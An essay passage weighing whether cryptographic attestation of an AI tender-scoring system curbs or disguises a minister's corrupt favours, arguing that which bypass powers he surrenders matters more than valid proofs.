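The best case for attestation is that it makes favours harder to hide. Without it, a minister can telephone an official about a road contract, and afterwards nobody can show why the losing builder lost. With it, he has to publish a new rule, override a recorded score, move the contract out of the system or switch the machine off. Each of these leaves a dated record that he can't blame on a clerk. Bidders, journalists and rivals all see the same record and know that the others have seen it, which makes it easier for them to act together. Even if today's courts protect him,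 prosecutors under the next government may still pursue him.

The minister may even benefit from the restriction. When the cousin asks for a favour, he can say that the system makes it impossible. An AI company could give the same answer to a president who wanted a loyal model. For the many officials below the minister who can't change the law or switch anything off, a verified system is a real barrier.

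The opposing argument is that attestation helps a corrupt ruler by certifying the part of the process he doesn't need to corrupt. He lets the AI score 99,997 tenders honestly and sends the three he cares about through the emergency route. When the road builder complains, the ruler invites it to check the hashes, which match. Judges and journalists who can't follow the cryptography may treat a valid attestation as proof of honesty and look less closely at the three contracts than they would have before. Albania's opposition feared something similar about Diella.

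Both arguments can be right about the same machine. A ruler who keeps every means of bypassing it can easily publish valid proofs whether he is honest or corrupt, so the proofs reveal little about which he is. If his rivals hold keys, new rules wait 90 days and the treasury will not release money without a receipt, an honest minister loses some convenience, while a corrupt one can no longer give his cousin the road contract. The road builder would therefore learn more from which of those powers the minister gave up, and whether he did so before the competition opened, than from another valid proof of its score of 71.
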